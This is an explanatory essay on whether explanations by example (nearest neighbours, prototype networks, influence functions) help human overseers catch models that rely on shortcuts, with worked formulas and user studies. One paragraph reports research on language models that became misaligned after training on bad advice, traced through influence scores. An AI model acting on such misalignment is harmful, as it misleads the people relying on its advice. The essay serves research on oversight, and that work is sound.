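# Do explanations by example help people catch AI models that rely on the wrong reasons?

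## Explanations by example and the overseer's task

An explanation by example accounts for an AI model's output by showing a person similar cases, or items of training data that shaped the output, next to the case the model has just judged. A dermatologist whose software calls a mole malignant might see five older photographs of moles, each with its diagnosis. The best-known alternative is the heatmap, which marks the parts of the input that mattered to the output, such as a patch of pixels or a few words in a sentence. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) sort explanation methods by the question each is used to answer. A heatmap shows which words counted most towards a prediction, while "influential examples" show which training cases influenced it.

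People who check AI systems are one audience for explanations by example. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes overseers as people who monitor a system and intervene when its outputs or workings create a risk of harm. Such an overseer decides whether to accept a model's output, or whether to approve the model for use at all. Gaube and colleagues think good oversight may depend on explanations. It is less clear whether examples are useful for this, especially when a model relies on the wrong reasons, such as an accident of its training data, a person's membership of some group, or a goal its developers did not want.

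### A husky on the snow

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection to the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many cases. Image classifiers that recognise cows in a pasture fail on cows at the beach because they relied on the grass. A classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays did well at the hospitals that supplied its training data but surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could guess fairly well from that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia. Researchers also call reliance on shortcuts Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but took its cues from the faces of its questioners (Steinmann and colleagues, 2024, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations,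 and Confounders*).

The best-known case is a deliberately flawed classifier from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016). The researchers trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier at first, and only three still did after seeing heatmaps (not examples) that marked the snow.

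Suppose a developer repeats this on a larger scale, with 500 photographs of wolves and 500 of huskies. Snow is on the ground in 490 of the wolf photographs but only 10 of the husky photographs. The trained model then misclassifies a new photograph of a husky on snow as a wolf. The examples the overseer sees next depend on how the software picks them.

### Three ways to pick the examples

The simplest way is to look for nearest neighbours, the training cases that lie closest to the new one. An image classifier turns each photograph, layer by layer, into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and computes the label from that list. The software stores the list for every training photograph, computes it for the new one, and measures the straight-line distance between them:

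distance(x, t) = √( (f₁(x) − f₁(t))² + (f₂(x) − f₂(t))² + … )

Here x is a training photograph, t is the new one, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the numbers in the model's list. The software then sorts the 1,000 training photographs by distance and shows the closest five or so.

Distance in this space depends on the features the model has learned, so photographs that are close together may not look similar to a person. Suppose the model represents each photograph with only two numbers, one that rises with snow and one that responds weakly to the shape of the muzzle. The new husky is at (0.90, 0.48). A wolf on snow at (0.88, 0.52) is 0.04 away, while a husky on a lawn at (0.10, 0.48) is 0.80 away. Because muzzle shape has little effect on the numbers, all the snowy photographs are close together, and wolves outnumber huskies among them 49 to 1. The overseer will most likely see five wolves on snow,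 which is equally consistent with a model that responds to snow and one that mistook a wolfish-looking dog for a wolf. The overseer will also see five photographs even when nothing in the training data is close to the new one, because the ranking always has a top five.

Prototype networks build the comparison with examples into the model. A prototype is a typical case, or part of one, that stands for a class. Madsen and colleagues call such models intrinsically interpretable, in contrast to "post-hoc" methods, which explain a model after training. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a prototype network that learned to identify 200 species of birds. Its first layers divide a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers. The network also has ten prototypes per species, each a list of the same length. During training,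 the algorithm sets each prototype to the closest list of numbers from a patch in the training photographs of its species, so that each prototype has a matching picture.

To judge a new photograph, ProtoPNet takes a prototype, computes its squared distance d² to each of the 49 patches, and converts each distance into a similarity:

similarity = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )

The small constant ε keeps the result finite when a patch matches exactly. A patch at a squared distance of 0.02 scores about 3.9, and one at a squared distance of 1 scores about 0.7. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest similarity among the 49 patches. Each class's score is a weighted sum of these similarities. The weights start at 1 for the class's own prototypes and −0.5 for all others, and the last stage of training adjusts them.

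A simplified model with two prototypes per class and the starting weights might classify the husky as a wolf. In this example, the similarities to the wolf prototypes are 4.0 for a patch of snow and 1.5 for a muzzle, and the similarities to the husky prototypes are 2.5 for a facial mask and 1.0 for a curled tail. The score for "wolf" is 4.0 + 1.5 − 0.5 × 3.5 = 3.75, and the score for "husky" is 3.5 − 0.5 × 5.5 = 0.75, which gives "wolf" a probability of 95%. If nothing in the image had matched the snow prototype, the scores would have been −0.25 and 2.75, and the model would have answered "husky".

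Each match has its own row on the screen, showing the crop from the training photograph, the patch of the new photograph that it matched, and the points that this added. One row would show bare snow and four points for "wolf", which is very clear evidence of a shortcut if the overseer reads the rows one by one. Nothing in the training procedure keeps snow out of the prototypes. Chen and colleagues penalise the network when a photograph contains a patch close to another class's prototype, which pushes each prototype towards features that are distinctive of its class. In a collection where huskies seldom stand on snow, snow is among the features most distinctive of wolves. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, found prototypes in trained networks that pointed at irrelevant background, though the rectangle that ProtoPNet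 draws can disguise this by including part of the foreground.

Influence functions belong to training data attribution, which estimates how much each training case contributed to an output. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, begin with a counterfactual: how would the prediction change if this training photograph had been missing? The direct way to find out is to remove the photograph and train again, 1,000 times over for 1,000 photographs. Koh and Liang instead took a formula from robust statistics that estimates the effect from the finished model. It gives the rate at which the model's loss on the new case t changes as one training case z receives slightly more weight in training:

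influence(z, t) = −∇L(t, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The symbols are easiest to follow from right to left.

- z is a training photograph together with its label, and θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the label in question a low probability.
- ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on z. It has one entry per parameter, and each entry states how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew.
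- H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss over all the training data, which describes how that loss curves around θ. Its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the pull of z into an estimated shift of the parameters. The shift is large in directions where the other training cases offer little resistance.
- ∇L(t, θ) is the gradient of the loss on the new case. The ᵀ marks a transpose, which lets the product come out as a single number.
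- The minus sign is there because extra weight on z moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on z.

With this sign convention, z supports the label if its influence is negative, because more weight on z would lower the loss on t, and works against the label if its influence is positive. Removing z changes its weight by −1/n, where n is the number of training cases, so it changes the loss on t by roughly −1/n times the influence. In the husky model, n is 1,000, so removing a photograph with an influence of −20 would raise the loss by about 0.02, and removing one with an influence of +100 would lower it by about 0.1. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, use the opposite sign, so that positive means helpful, and call helpful cases proponents and harmful ones opponents.

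They also point out that t can be any label, not just the true one. For the husky, "which photographs support the answer *wolf*?" and "which support *husky*?" are therefore different questions. (In a two-class logistic model, changing the label exactly reverses the ranking.) An overseer who asks about "wolf" would see a column of proponents and a column of opponents. The proponents would be wolves on snow, much like the nearest neighbours. The opponents would probably include the ten huskies on snow, ranked near the top, since Koh and Liang show for logistic regression that training cases with a high loss gain influence, and a snow detector gets these huskies wrong. The influence display may therefore show the contrast between wolves and huskies on snow that the nearest-neighbour display leaves out. Similarity alone would not always identify opponents. In a test with handwritten digits, Koh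 and Liang found an image of a 7 that made their model less likely to classify another 7 correctly.

The formula assumes that training has reached the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss. This is not true of deep networks, so the scores for them are estimates that contain errors.

### Wrong answers and wrong reasons

A wrong answer is an incorrect output, while a wrong reason is an improper basis for an output that may itself be correct. An overseer could catch both in the example of the husky on the snow. The wrong answer is much easier to catch, because anyone who knows dogs can see what the animal is without an explanation. But huskies look like wolves, and even a sound model would sometimes confuse the two, so an overseer who only corrects the label learns nothing about the role of the snow.

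Without that photograph, the developer has only 400 new pictures from the same sources to test the model on, 200 of wolves on snow and 200 of huskies on grass. The model labels all 400 correctly. An overseer who checks every output against the true label finds no errors, even though the model used the wrong reason every time.

Geirhos and colleagues explain why more testing of the same kind cannot help. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training data, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. At least three rules fit the original pictures, because the network could go by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were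 smaller. All three rules score alike on test pictures that follow the training pattern. Pictures that break the pattern can separate them, but someone has to work out which pattern to break. For example, stars and moons of random size would expose a rule that counts pixels, but not one that goes by position.

The worse model can score higher on an ordinary test. Ribeiro and colleagues compared two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. One learned from the original posts, which included header lines and author names that gave the answer away, and the other from a version with many of those features removed. On held-out posts from the same collection, the first scored 94.0% and the second 88.6%. On web pages about religion from elsewhere, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. Other datasets have this problem too, since test data often contain the same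 accidental correlations as training data, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026).

Wrong answers and wrong reasons also call for different action. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one faulty report, from systemic oversight, in which a developer watches a system over many cases and retrains it if necessary. Overriding an output corrects a wrong answer but does little about a wrong reason, since later outputs will rest on the same basis. The remedy for a wrong reason is to withhold approval or change the model. Some wrong reasons are hard to detect in a single case. Gaube and colleagues give the example of fairness between groups, which overseers monitor across many decisions.

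### How to score an overseer

According to Gaube and colleagues' general account of monitoring, an example can help only if the overseer has access to the relevant cue, notices it, and interprets it correctly. Five examples of wolves on snow give the overseer access to the cue, which is the snow. The overseer may still look only at the animals, or may notice the snow but misinterpret it, concluding that wolves live in cold places.

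Signal detection theory is the usual tool for measuring an overseer's success. Psychologists developed it for tasks in which people must tell two kinds of stimulus apart. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs. They add that judging unfairness first requires choosing a standard of fairness. When the task is approving models, a hit means rejecting a model that relies on a shortcut, and a false alarm means rejecting a sound one.

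Two hypothetical overseers, Ana and Ben, each judge 100 shortcut models and 100 sound ones. Ana rejects 70 of the shortcut models and 20 of the sound ones, while Ben rejects 70 of each. Their hit rates are identical, so they would score equally well in a study that used only shortcut models, even though Ben would have done as well by rejecting 70% of the models at random.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the formula that tells them apart:

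d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the curve to its left. For Ana, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ ("d-prime") is about 1.4. For Ben the two terms are equal and d′ is 0, which means that he cannot distinguish shortcut models from sound ones at all. This quantity is what discrimination refers to from here on. Ben is merely suspicious, and a second measure captures that:

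c = −( z(H) + z(F) ) / 2

A negative c means a general leaning towards "reject", as with Ben (−0.52), and a positive c means a leaning towards "accept", as with Ana (0.16). The two measures can change independently. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which instructions about reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told the guilty from the innocent.

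In these terms, unwarranted trust means accepting more models without getting better at telling sound ones from faulty ones. Suppose that Ana starts to receive similar cases with every output and finds them reassuring. She now rejects 50 of the shortcut models and 9 of the sound ones. Her d′ is 1.34, almost unchanged, but she accepts 141 of the 200 models instead of 110, and 20 of the additional ones are faulty. She could truthfully report that the examples had raised her confidence, even though they had not improved her judgement.

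The measure is independent of an overseer's general tendency to accept or reject models only if the overseer's impressions of sound and faulty models both follow bell curves of the same width. Researchers can check this with graded ratings, but not with accept-or-reject decisions alone. If an overseer rejects all or none of the models of one kind, as can easily happen with few trials, researchers cannot calculate the measure without first adjusting the rates.

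There are three views on whether examples help an overseer tell models that rely on the right reasons from models that rely on the wrong ones. The first is that examples reveal wrong reasons, as one would expect if Koh and Liang are right that influence functions are useful for debugging models. The second is that examples mainly build unwarranted trust, because almost any output looks well founded beside a row of similar cases. The third is that examples help only an overseer who already has a suspicion to test, such as one who looks at the five wolves already wondering whether the model relies on the snow.

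## The view that similar cases reveal wrong reasons

The argument for examples is based on the idea that models learn shortcuts from their training data. A model can only connect snow with wolves if its training photographs contain wolves on snow. When it relies on snow to judge a new photograph, the training photographs closest to the new one, or those that most influenced the answer, should tend to show snow too. People are good at seeing what a set of cases has in common, so an overseer who looks at these photographs should notice the snow, even when the model's answer is correct.

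Advocates think examples can reveal things that heatmaps cannot. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, argue that a heatmap may show which parts of an input were important, but not why. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, built a case in which the heatmap misses the shortcut altogether. They trained an image classifier to tell sheep from cows, and put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training photographs of sheep but not of the test photographs. The classifier came to rely on the square, so it often mistook new sheep for cows. For one of these errors, the heatmap mostly highlighted the sheep, since the photograph had no square to highlight. The most influential training photographs showed sheep with red squares. (A random handful of the training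 sheep would probably have shown the square too, so the result is better evidence for looking at training data than for any particular way of picking it.)

Hardly anyone disputes that models learn shortcuts from data that contain them. The reverse does not hold, because a model may ignore many of the accidental patterns in its data. *UNMASK* (2026) defines a spurious correlation between an attribute a and a label y as any case where knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label:

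P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y)

In the husky collection, half of the photographs show wolves, but 98% of the snowy ones do (490 of 500), so snow easily meets the definition. If the wolf photographs were also darker than the others, darkness would meet the definition too, whether or not the model used darkness. An overseer who notices that all the similar cases are dark may therefore have learned only about the data.

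### Tracing errors to the training data

The next step in the argument is that the cases a method picks out will contain the fault. In one of the clearest demonstrations, Koh and Liang (2017) trained a logistic regression model on the hospital records of 20,000 diabetic patients, each described by 127 features, to predict who would be readmitted within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not, so three of the remaining four had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many of the children in the test set.

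The cause would have been hard to find by inspecting the model directly, because 14 other features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child. Koh and Liang instead picked one misclassified child at random and computed the influence of every training patient on that prediction. The four remaining children had the most influence, each 30 to 40 times as much as the next patient. That list would give an overseer a strong hint about the cause, since the dataset was made up almost entirely of adults.

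Influential cases can also distinguish two models that give the same correct answer. Koh and Liang trained a neural network and a simpler classifier to tell dogs from fish, then examined a photograph of a fish that both classified correctly. For the simpler classifier, the most influential training photographs were those with pixels similar to the fish photograph's. For the network, the most helpful ones indicated that it had learned the distinctive look of a clownfish. But some of the training photographs that most helped the network recognise the fish were of dogs, so an overseer would have trouble finding a feature common to them all.

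In their best-known experiment on faulty data, Koh and Liang took 4,147 emails, switched the labels of a random 10%, and trained a logistic regression model to detect spam. To find the wrong labels, they ranked the emails by the influence of each email on itself, which estimates how much the model's loss on an email would rise if that email were removed from training. Suppose an ordinary message about a meeting is labelled "spam". Few other emails support that label, so the model fits it mainly because it trained on that email, and removing the email would sharply raise the loss on it. Removing a correctly labelled message about a meeting would change little, because many similar emails have the same label.

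Checking emails in this order uncovered the wrong labels faster than checking them at random or starting with those that had the highest training loss. Koh and Liang simulated the reviewer with a program that corrected every wrong label it reached. The experiment therefore shows that influence can help a reviewer decide where to look, but it did not test whether a person would recognise the errors. Researchers still use the test to compare methods. *f-INE* (2025) repeated it on handwritten digits with 20% of the labels wrong, and its newer method did 3.83% better than influence functions on average.

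Random mistakes also differ from a shortcut because they have no pattern to find. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) tested something closer to a systematic fault by putting all the errors into one class, as can happen when annotators misjudge one group of people more often than others. They relabelled 20% of the 9s as 4s in a collection of handwritten 4s and 9s. For one test digit that the trained model misclassified, the ten training digits that contributed most to the error were all 9s labelled "4". Across the whole training set, a threshold on each digit's average influence on the misclassified test digits flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones.

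The same procedure worked much less well on chest X-rays. The model had to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and the researchers changed 20% of the positive labels to negative. Of the ten most harmful X-rays for one misclassified scan, three had wrong labels. If 20% of labels are wrong, ten X-rays picked at random would include three or more wrong labels about one time in three, so this is weak evidence, although Jørgensen and colleagues consider it significant given that rate. Mislabelled X-rays also tended to have higher scores across the training set, which is better evidence, though their scores overlapped a lot with those of the other X-rays. The researchers suggest that the model may not have fully learned the structure of the images, and that their estimate suffered because they computed the Hessian for the last layer only.

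The X-rays are also harder for an overseer to check, because it takes a radiologist to see an effusion in a scan labelled "no effusion", while anyone can see that a 9 has the label "4". Seven of the ten X-rays had correct labels, and some of these contained odd patterns or artifacts that could easily have misled a reviewer.

### Word overlap in language inference

Han and colleagues studied a real shortcut in natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. Earlier research had suggested that such models rely on word overlap, answering "follows" when the second sentence reuses the words of the first. Han and colleagues reasoned that if a model relies on overlap for an answer, the training pairs that most influenced that answer should also have high overlap.

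Researchers trained a version of BERT, a language model from Google, on 10,000 sentence pairs to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first. It was right on 84.6% of ordinary test pairs. They then tested it on a diagnostic set in which the second sentence always reuses words from the first but follows from it only half of the time. The model correctly answered that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary". The training pairs that most supported this answer had nothing to do with managers or encouragement. One paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price", and another was the same sentence twice. The two halves of each pair shared most of their words. The model may therefore have been right because of this overlap and not because it could handle the passive voice.

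Han and colleagues then measured the pattern by plotting, for each test pair, the word overlap of every training pair against its influence and fitting a quadratic curve. A large positive coefficient means that overlap is high both among the training pairs that most supported the answer and among those that most opposed it. The average coefficient was about 0.0033 for the diagnostic pairs and 0.00065 for 50 ordinary pairs, so overlap seems to have mattered less on ordinary text. The influential examples also changed with the cues in the sentence, as the argument predicts. When the researchers put a "not" into the second sentence, the coefficient for overlap fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053, while the coefficient for negation rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027.

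They also tested whether the influential pairs affected the model's answers. Retraining without the 10% that most supported an answer lowered the model's confidence in it by 11.62% on average, while removing a random 10% made almost no difference. This does not prove that the model relied on word overlap, since pairs that share many words may also be alike in other ways. Han and colleagues call finding an artifact in the most influential examples a "necessary" but not a "sufficient" condition for concluding that the model used it.

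In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that contain a given grammatical pattern or fact, then tested whether influence scores would identify those sentences. On average, the highest-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact.

The demonstrations give fair support to the claim that influential cases tend to carry a model's fault, at least for small models and simple faults. They give less support to the same claim about nearest neighbours, which none of them tested. They also provide little evidence on whether an overseer would notice the fault, because in most of them the researchers already knew what it was. Koh and Liang had removed the children, Jørgensen and colleagues had switched the labels, and Bacha and George had added the red squares. Han and colleagues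 did not plant the word overlap, but they knew from earlier work to look for it.

### What people learn from a set of examples

The claim about people comes from psychology. Kim, Rudin and Shah (2015), in *The Bayesian Case Model*, cite research on experienced firefighters, who decide what to do by matching a new situation to typical ones they know. Their system sorts data into clusters and represents each cluster by a prototype. They compared it with an older method that describes a cluster by its most common features.

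Twenty-four people each saw only the ingredients of 16 recipes and assigned each recipe to one of four to six clusters. For half of the recipes, the description of each cluster listed the ingredients of one typical recipe. For the other half, it was an equally long list of the cluster's top ingredients. Participants chose the right cluster 85.9% of the time with the typical recipes and 71.3% with the top ingredients. They took about as long with both, and their ratings showed no clear preference for either. Kim and colleagues infer that participants did not realise they had done better with the typical recipes. This is good evidence that people can infer a category from one well-chosen case, though most people already know categories like the ones used, such as chili.

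Prototypes leave out the exceptions. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, therefore added "criticisms", which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. For each case x, the method computes

f(x) = (average similarity of x to all the data) − (average similarity of x to the prototypes)

It then picks cases for which f(x) is far from zero, preferring a varied selection. Among photographs of one breed of dog, the criticisms included dogs in costumes. In the husky collection, the wolf prototypes would all show snow, and the criticisms might well include some of the ten wolves without it. That contrast could make an overseer think about the background.

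In a pilot study, participants looked at groups of animals of the same kind, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and decided which group a new photograph belonged to. They were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with the same number of random photographs, and 56% with all the photographs. Strikingly, a few well-chosen photographs helped more than the whole collection. But the study had only four participants, so the gap between 87.5% and 75% could easily be chance. Jitkrittum (2017) listed the small number of participants among the open questions about the paper in slides on *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*.

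Both of these studies were about understanding data, whereas *PROTOTEX* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) tested whether examples help people understand a model's decisions. The model is a prototype network that detects propaganda in sentences from news articles. It explains each decision with five training sentences, one for each of the five prototypes that contributed most. The researchers chose 20 test sentences, half of which the model had classified wrongly, and collected 540 responses from online workers. They told the workers in advance that the model was wrong half of the time.

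Workers who saw only the sentence correctly judged whether it was propaganda in 59% of cases. Adding five random training sentences lowered this to 44%. With the model's own examples and its prediction, workers reached 84% on sentences the model had classified correctly, but only 26% on those it had misclassified. With the examples but no prediction, they reached 38% on the misclassified sentences. Even when workers didn't see the prediction, the examples evidently moved their judgements towards the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. At a model accuracy of 50%, workers did worse with the model's examples than with no examples.

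In a second task, workers had to predict the model's decision from the five sentences. They succeeded 50% of the time with the model's examples and 43.3% with random ones. Guessing would succeed 40% of the time. They did better when the model was right (57%) than when it was wrong (43%). Some workers may have judged the sentence themselves, which gives the correct prediction whenever both they and the model are right. An overseer who looks for wrong reasons needs to predict the model when it departs from good judgement, and the examples helped little in those cases.

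The three studies support the idea that people can infer a category from examples. None of them had participants look for a hidden fault, which is harder because the overseer does not know in advance which of the examples' many shared features to look for. For example, five pictures of wolves on snow all show wolves, all show an outdoor scene, and perhaps all show the animal facing the camera. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) object that users must work out for themselves what made the examples influential.

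Some film reviews contain a rating such as "8/10", and a model that should judge the text can use the rating instead. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had a program list the most frequent words in the influential training reviews for each test review. A rating never appeared in the top five. When the program first picked out the word in each training review that contributed most to its influence, the best version of the method put a rating in the top five for 99% of the test reviews. Counting words is a crude stand-in for a human reader, but it shows that the influential reviews did contain ratings, among hundreds of other words. In their small user study, which did ask people to look for artifacts, examples with highlighted words also worked better than examples alone.

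Specialists can fail at this too. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) examined language models that became misaligned after training on bad advice. Influence scores identified training examples that made the misalignment worse or better. When the researchers looked for what the worst examples had in common, they found that influence correlated somewhat with how wrong and how assertive the advice was. But filtering the data by these qualities worked less well than filtering by the scores, and they found no convincing explanation of why some of the advice was more harmful.

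## The view that similar cases mainly build unwarranted trust

Sceptics can grant that similar cases often contain the fault, but they doubt that an overseer will notice it, because a row of photographs that resemble the new one, all with the label the model has just given, looks like support for that label. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), a participant who had seen pictures similar to the one in question said of the AI, "I knew that it had data backing it up". Sceptics argue that an overseer would get the same impression if the model had relied on the wrong reason. Examples would then make overseers more likely to accept the model's answers without making them better at telling when it had relied on the wrong reason.

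### Why resemblance leaves the reason open

Nearest neighbours usually have the label that the model predicted, because the model computes the label from the same numbers that the software uses to measure distance. ProtoPNet explains a prediction with prototypes of the predicted class. In both cases, the examples therefore tend to match the prediction, whatever the model relied on.

This agreement can be worth very little. Suppose a model trained on the husky collection correctly labels a new photograph of a wolf on snow as "wolf". If the model is sound and goes by the animal, the nearest neighbours are wolves, and 98% of the wolves in the collection are on snow. If it goes by the snow, the nearest neighbours are snowy photographs, and 98% of those show wolves. Assuming the neighbours are otherwise a random selection, the probability of seeing five wolves on snow is the same in both cases:

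0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, then gives the odds that the model uses the shortcut:

odds after = odds before × P(five wolves on snow | shortcut) / P(five wolves on snow | sound)

The two probabilities are equal, so the odds should not change. It is a mistake to find the five wolves reassuring or to conclude from them that the model relies on snow, although an overseer who draws the second conclusion at least has a suspicion to test. The neighbours are informative only in the other 10% of cases, when they include a husky on snow or a wolf on grass.

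The five photographs also share features other than snow. If they share six features, such as grey fur, upright ears and bare trees in the background, the model could be using any one or any combination of them, which makes 2⁶ − 1 = 63 possible reasons. More photographs from the same collection won't narrow these down much if the features nearly always occur together there, as shape and position did in Geirhos and colleagues' images of stars and moons.

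*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can work out the reason for a system's advice from examples. In the experiment, 45 people imagined they had type 1 diabetes and received advice from a fictitious system to take more or less insulin than usual. Each situation listed three factors, such as the temperature, planned exercise and hours of sleep, and one of them determined the advice. Some participants saw a rule that stated when the advice would change. Others saw two past situations, one in which the same advice had proved correct and one in which the opposite advice had proved correct. A control group saw no explanation.

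After 18 practice situations, participants predicted the advice in 30 new ones and named the decisive factor. The control group named the right factor nearly 70% of the time, where guessing would have given 33%. The group with rules did significantly better, while the group with examples did about as well as the control group. This is fairly direct evidence for the sceptics, particularly as the examples included a contrasting case. But several participants did not understand why the display highlighted a factor, and van der Waa and colleagues suggest that people may need more practice to learn from examples.

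### Belief in wrong predictions

Prototype networks avoid part of this problem, because their displays mark the patch of the photograph that matched each prototype. An overseer can use these matches only if they make sense to a person. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this in *HIVE*, using 19 studies, each with 50 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Most participants knew little about machine learning.

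The researchers compared four explanation methods on photographs of 200 bird species. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree both use prototypes, and ProtoTree arranges them in a decision tree that checks at each step whether a prototype is present in the photograph. The other two produce heatmaps. GradCAM marks the regions that influenced an ordinary network's prediction, and BagNet adds up evidence from small patches and colours each patch by how much it contributed. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to judge by the explanation rather than their knowledge of birds.

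In the "agreement" task, participants saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and said how confident they were that it was correct.

| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Incorrect predictions believed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (prototypes) | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 |
| ProtoTree (prototypes) | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 |
| GradCAM (heatmap) | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 |
| BagNet (heatmap) | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 |

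The last column gives the d′ calculated from these averages, counting disbelief in an incorrect prediction as a hit. All four values are low compared with the d′ of about 1.4 for Ana, the hypothetical overseer. With ProtoTree, participants could hardly tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. They did no better in a second version of the study, which asked them to pick the first step of the tree they disagreed with. They answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so the problem was not that they misunderstood decision trees.

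Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to trust predictions even when they are wrong. However, they compared their results with chance rather than with a group that saw no explanation, because the species names were hidden and such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions. The study therefore shows that people were poor at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones, but not that the explanations made them more trusting. People might believe 60% of a computer's wrong answers because they expect computers to be right. The figures are also no worse for examples than for heatmaps. ProtoPNet had the lowest rate of belief in incorrect predictions, at 53.6%, and its participants differed so much from one another that this rate is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

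People did somewhat better when they could compare explanations. In the "distinction" task, they saw explanations for four possible species and had to choose the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. On photographs that the model had classified correctly, they succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, where they had to complete the last two steps of the tree themselves. With heatmaps, they succeeded 71.2% of the time using GradCAM and 45.6% using BagNet.

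Participants also rated how similar each matched patch was to its prototype. For ProtoTree, their ratings were almost unrelated to the model's similarity scores (correlation 0.06). The evidence on ProtoPNet is weaker. Kim and colleagues looked for a negative rank correlation, presumably because they gave the model's best match rank 1, and found −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other. Neither was statistically significant, but the reported p-values (0.49 and 0.12) imply that each correlation used only ten data points, so even a fairly strong relationship could fail to reach significance.

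Davoodi and colleagues criticise the study for asking participants for fine-grained ratings, which different people use differently, and for hiding the scores that ProtoPNet gives to each match. These scores matter for catching shortcuts, because an overseer who sees that a patch of snow added four points for "wolf" has much better evidence than one who sees only the patch. However, the researchers who ran the study simplified the displays because people in their pilot studies had found the full ProtoTree explanation overwhelming.

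At the end of each study, participants learned how well they had done, and their ratings of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 on average. They still wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2% more accurate before they would switch to it for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones such as autonomous driving. This supports the sceptics' concern that people may like explanations for reasons unrelated to how much they help.

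### When higher trust is proper

Advocates of examples can reply that people should trust a model that is usually right. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that the model is right with probability p, and that an overseer starts to accept x percentage points more of its outputs, right and wrong alike. The overseer gains a correct decision with each additional right output and loses one with each additional wrong output, so the share of correct decisions changes by

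x·p − x·(1 − p) = x(2p − 1)

If the model is right 90% of the time and the overseer indiscriminately accepts 10 percentage points more of its outputs, correct decisions rise by 8 percentage points. Examples that only reassured would therefore still help an overseer who had been rejecting too many good outputs.

This reply doesn't address models that give correct answers for the wrong reasons. The snow detector was right on all 400 of the developer's new photographs, so by this formula the overseer should accept all its outputs, and would then be unprepared for its error on the first husky on snow. Even where only wrong answers matter, examples are more useful if they raise acceptance of correct outputs more than acceptance of incorrect ones. The bird studies cannot show whether this happened because they have no baseline, but several other experiments provide relevant evidence.

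The results least favourable to examples come from three experiments on handwritten digits in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021). The researchers worked out how much each feature mattered to a neural network's answer, and used these weights to find the nearest neighbours to show as examples. Participants judged the network's answers with or without these examples, and the share of wrong answers ranged from 3% to 60%. The only effect of the examples was that people judged the network's errors to be "less incorrect".

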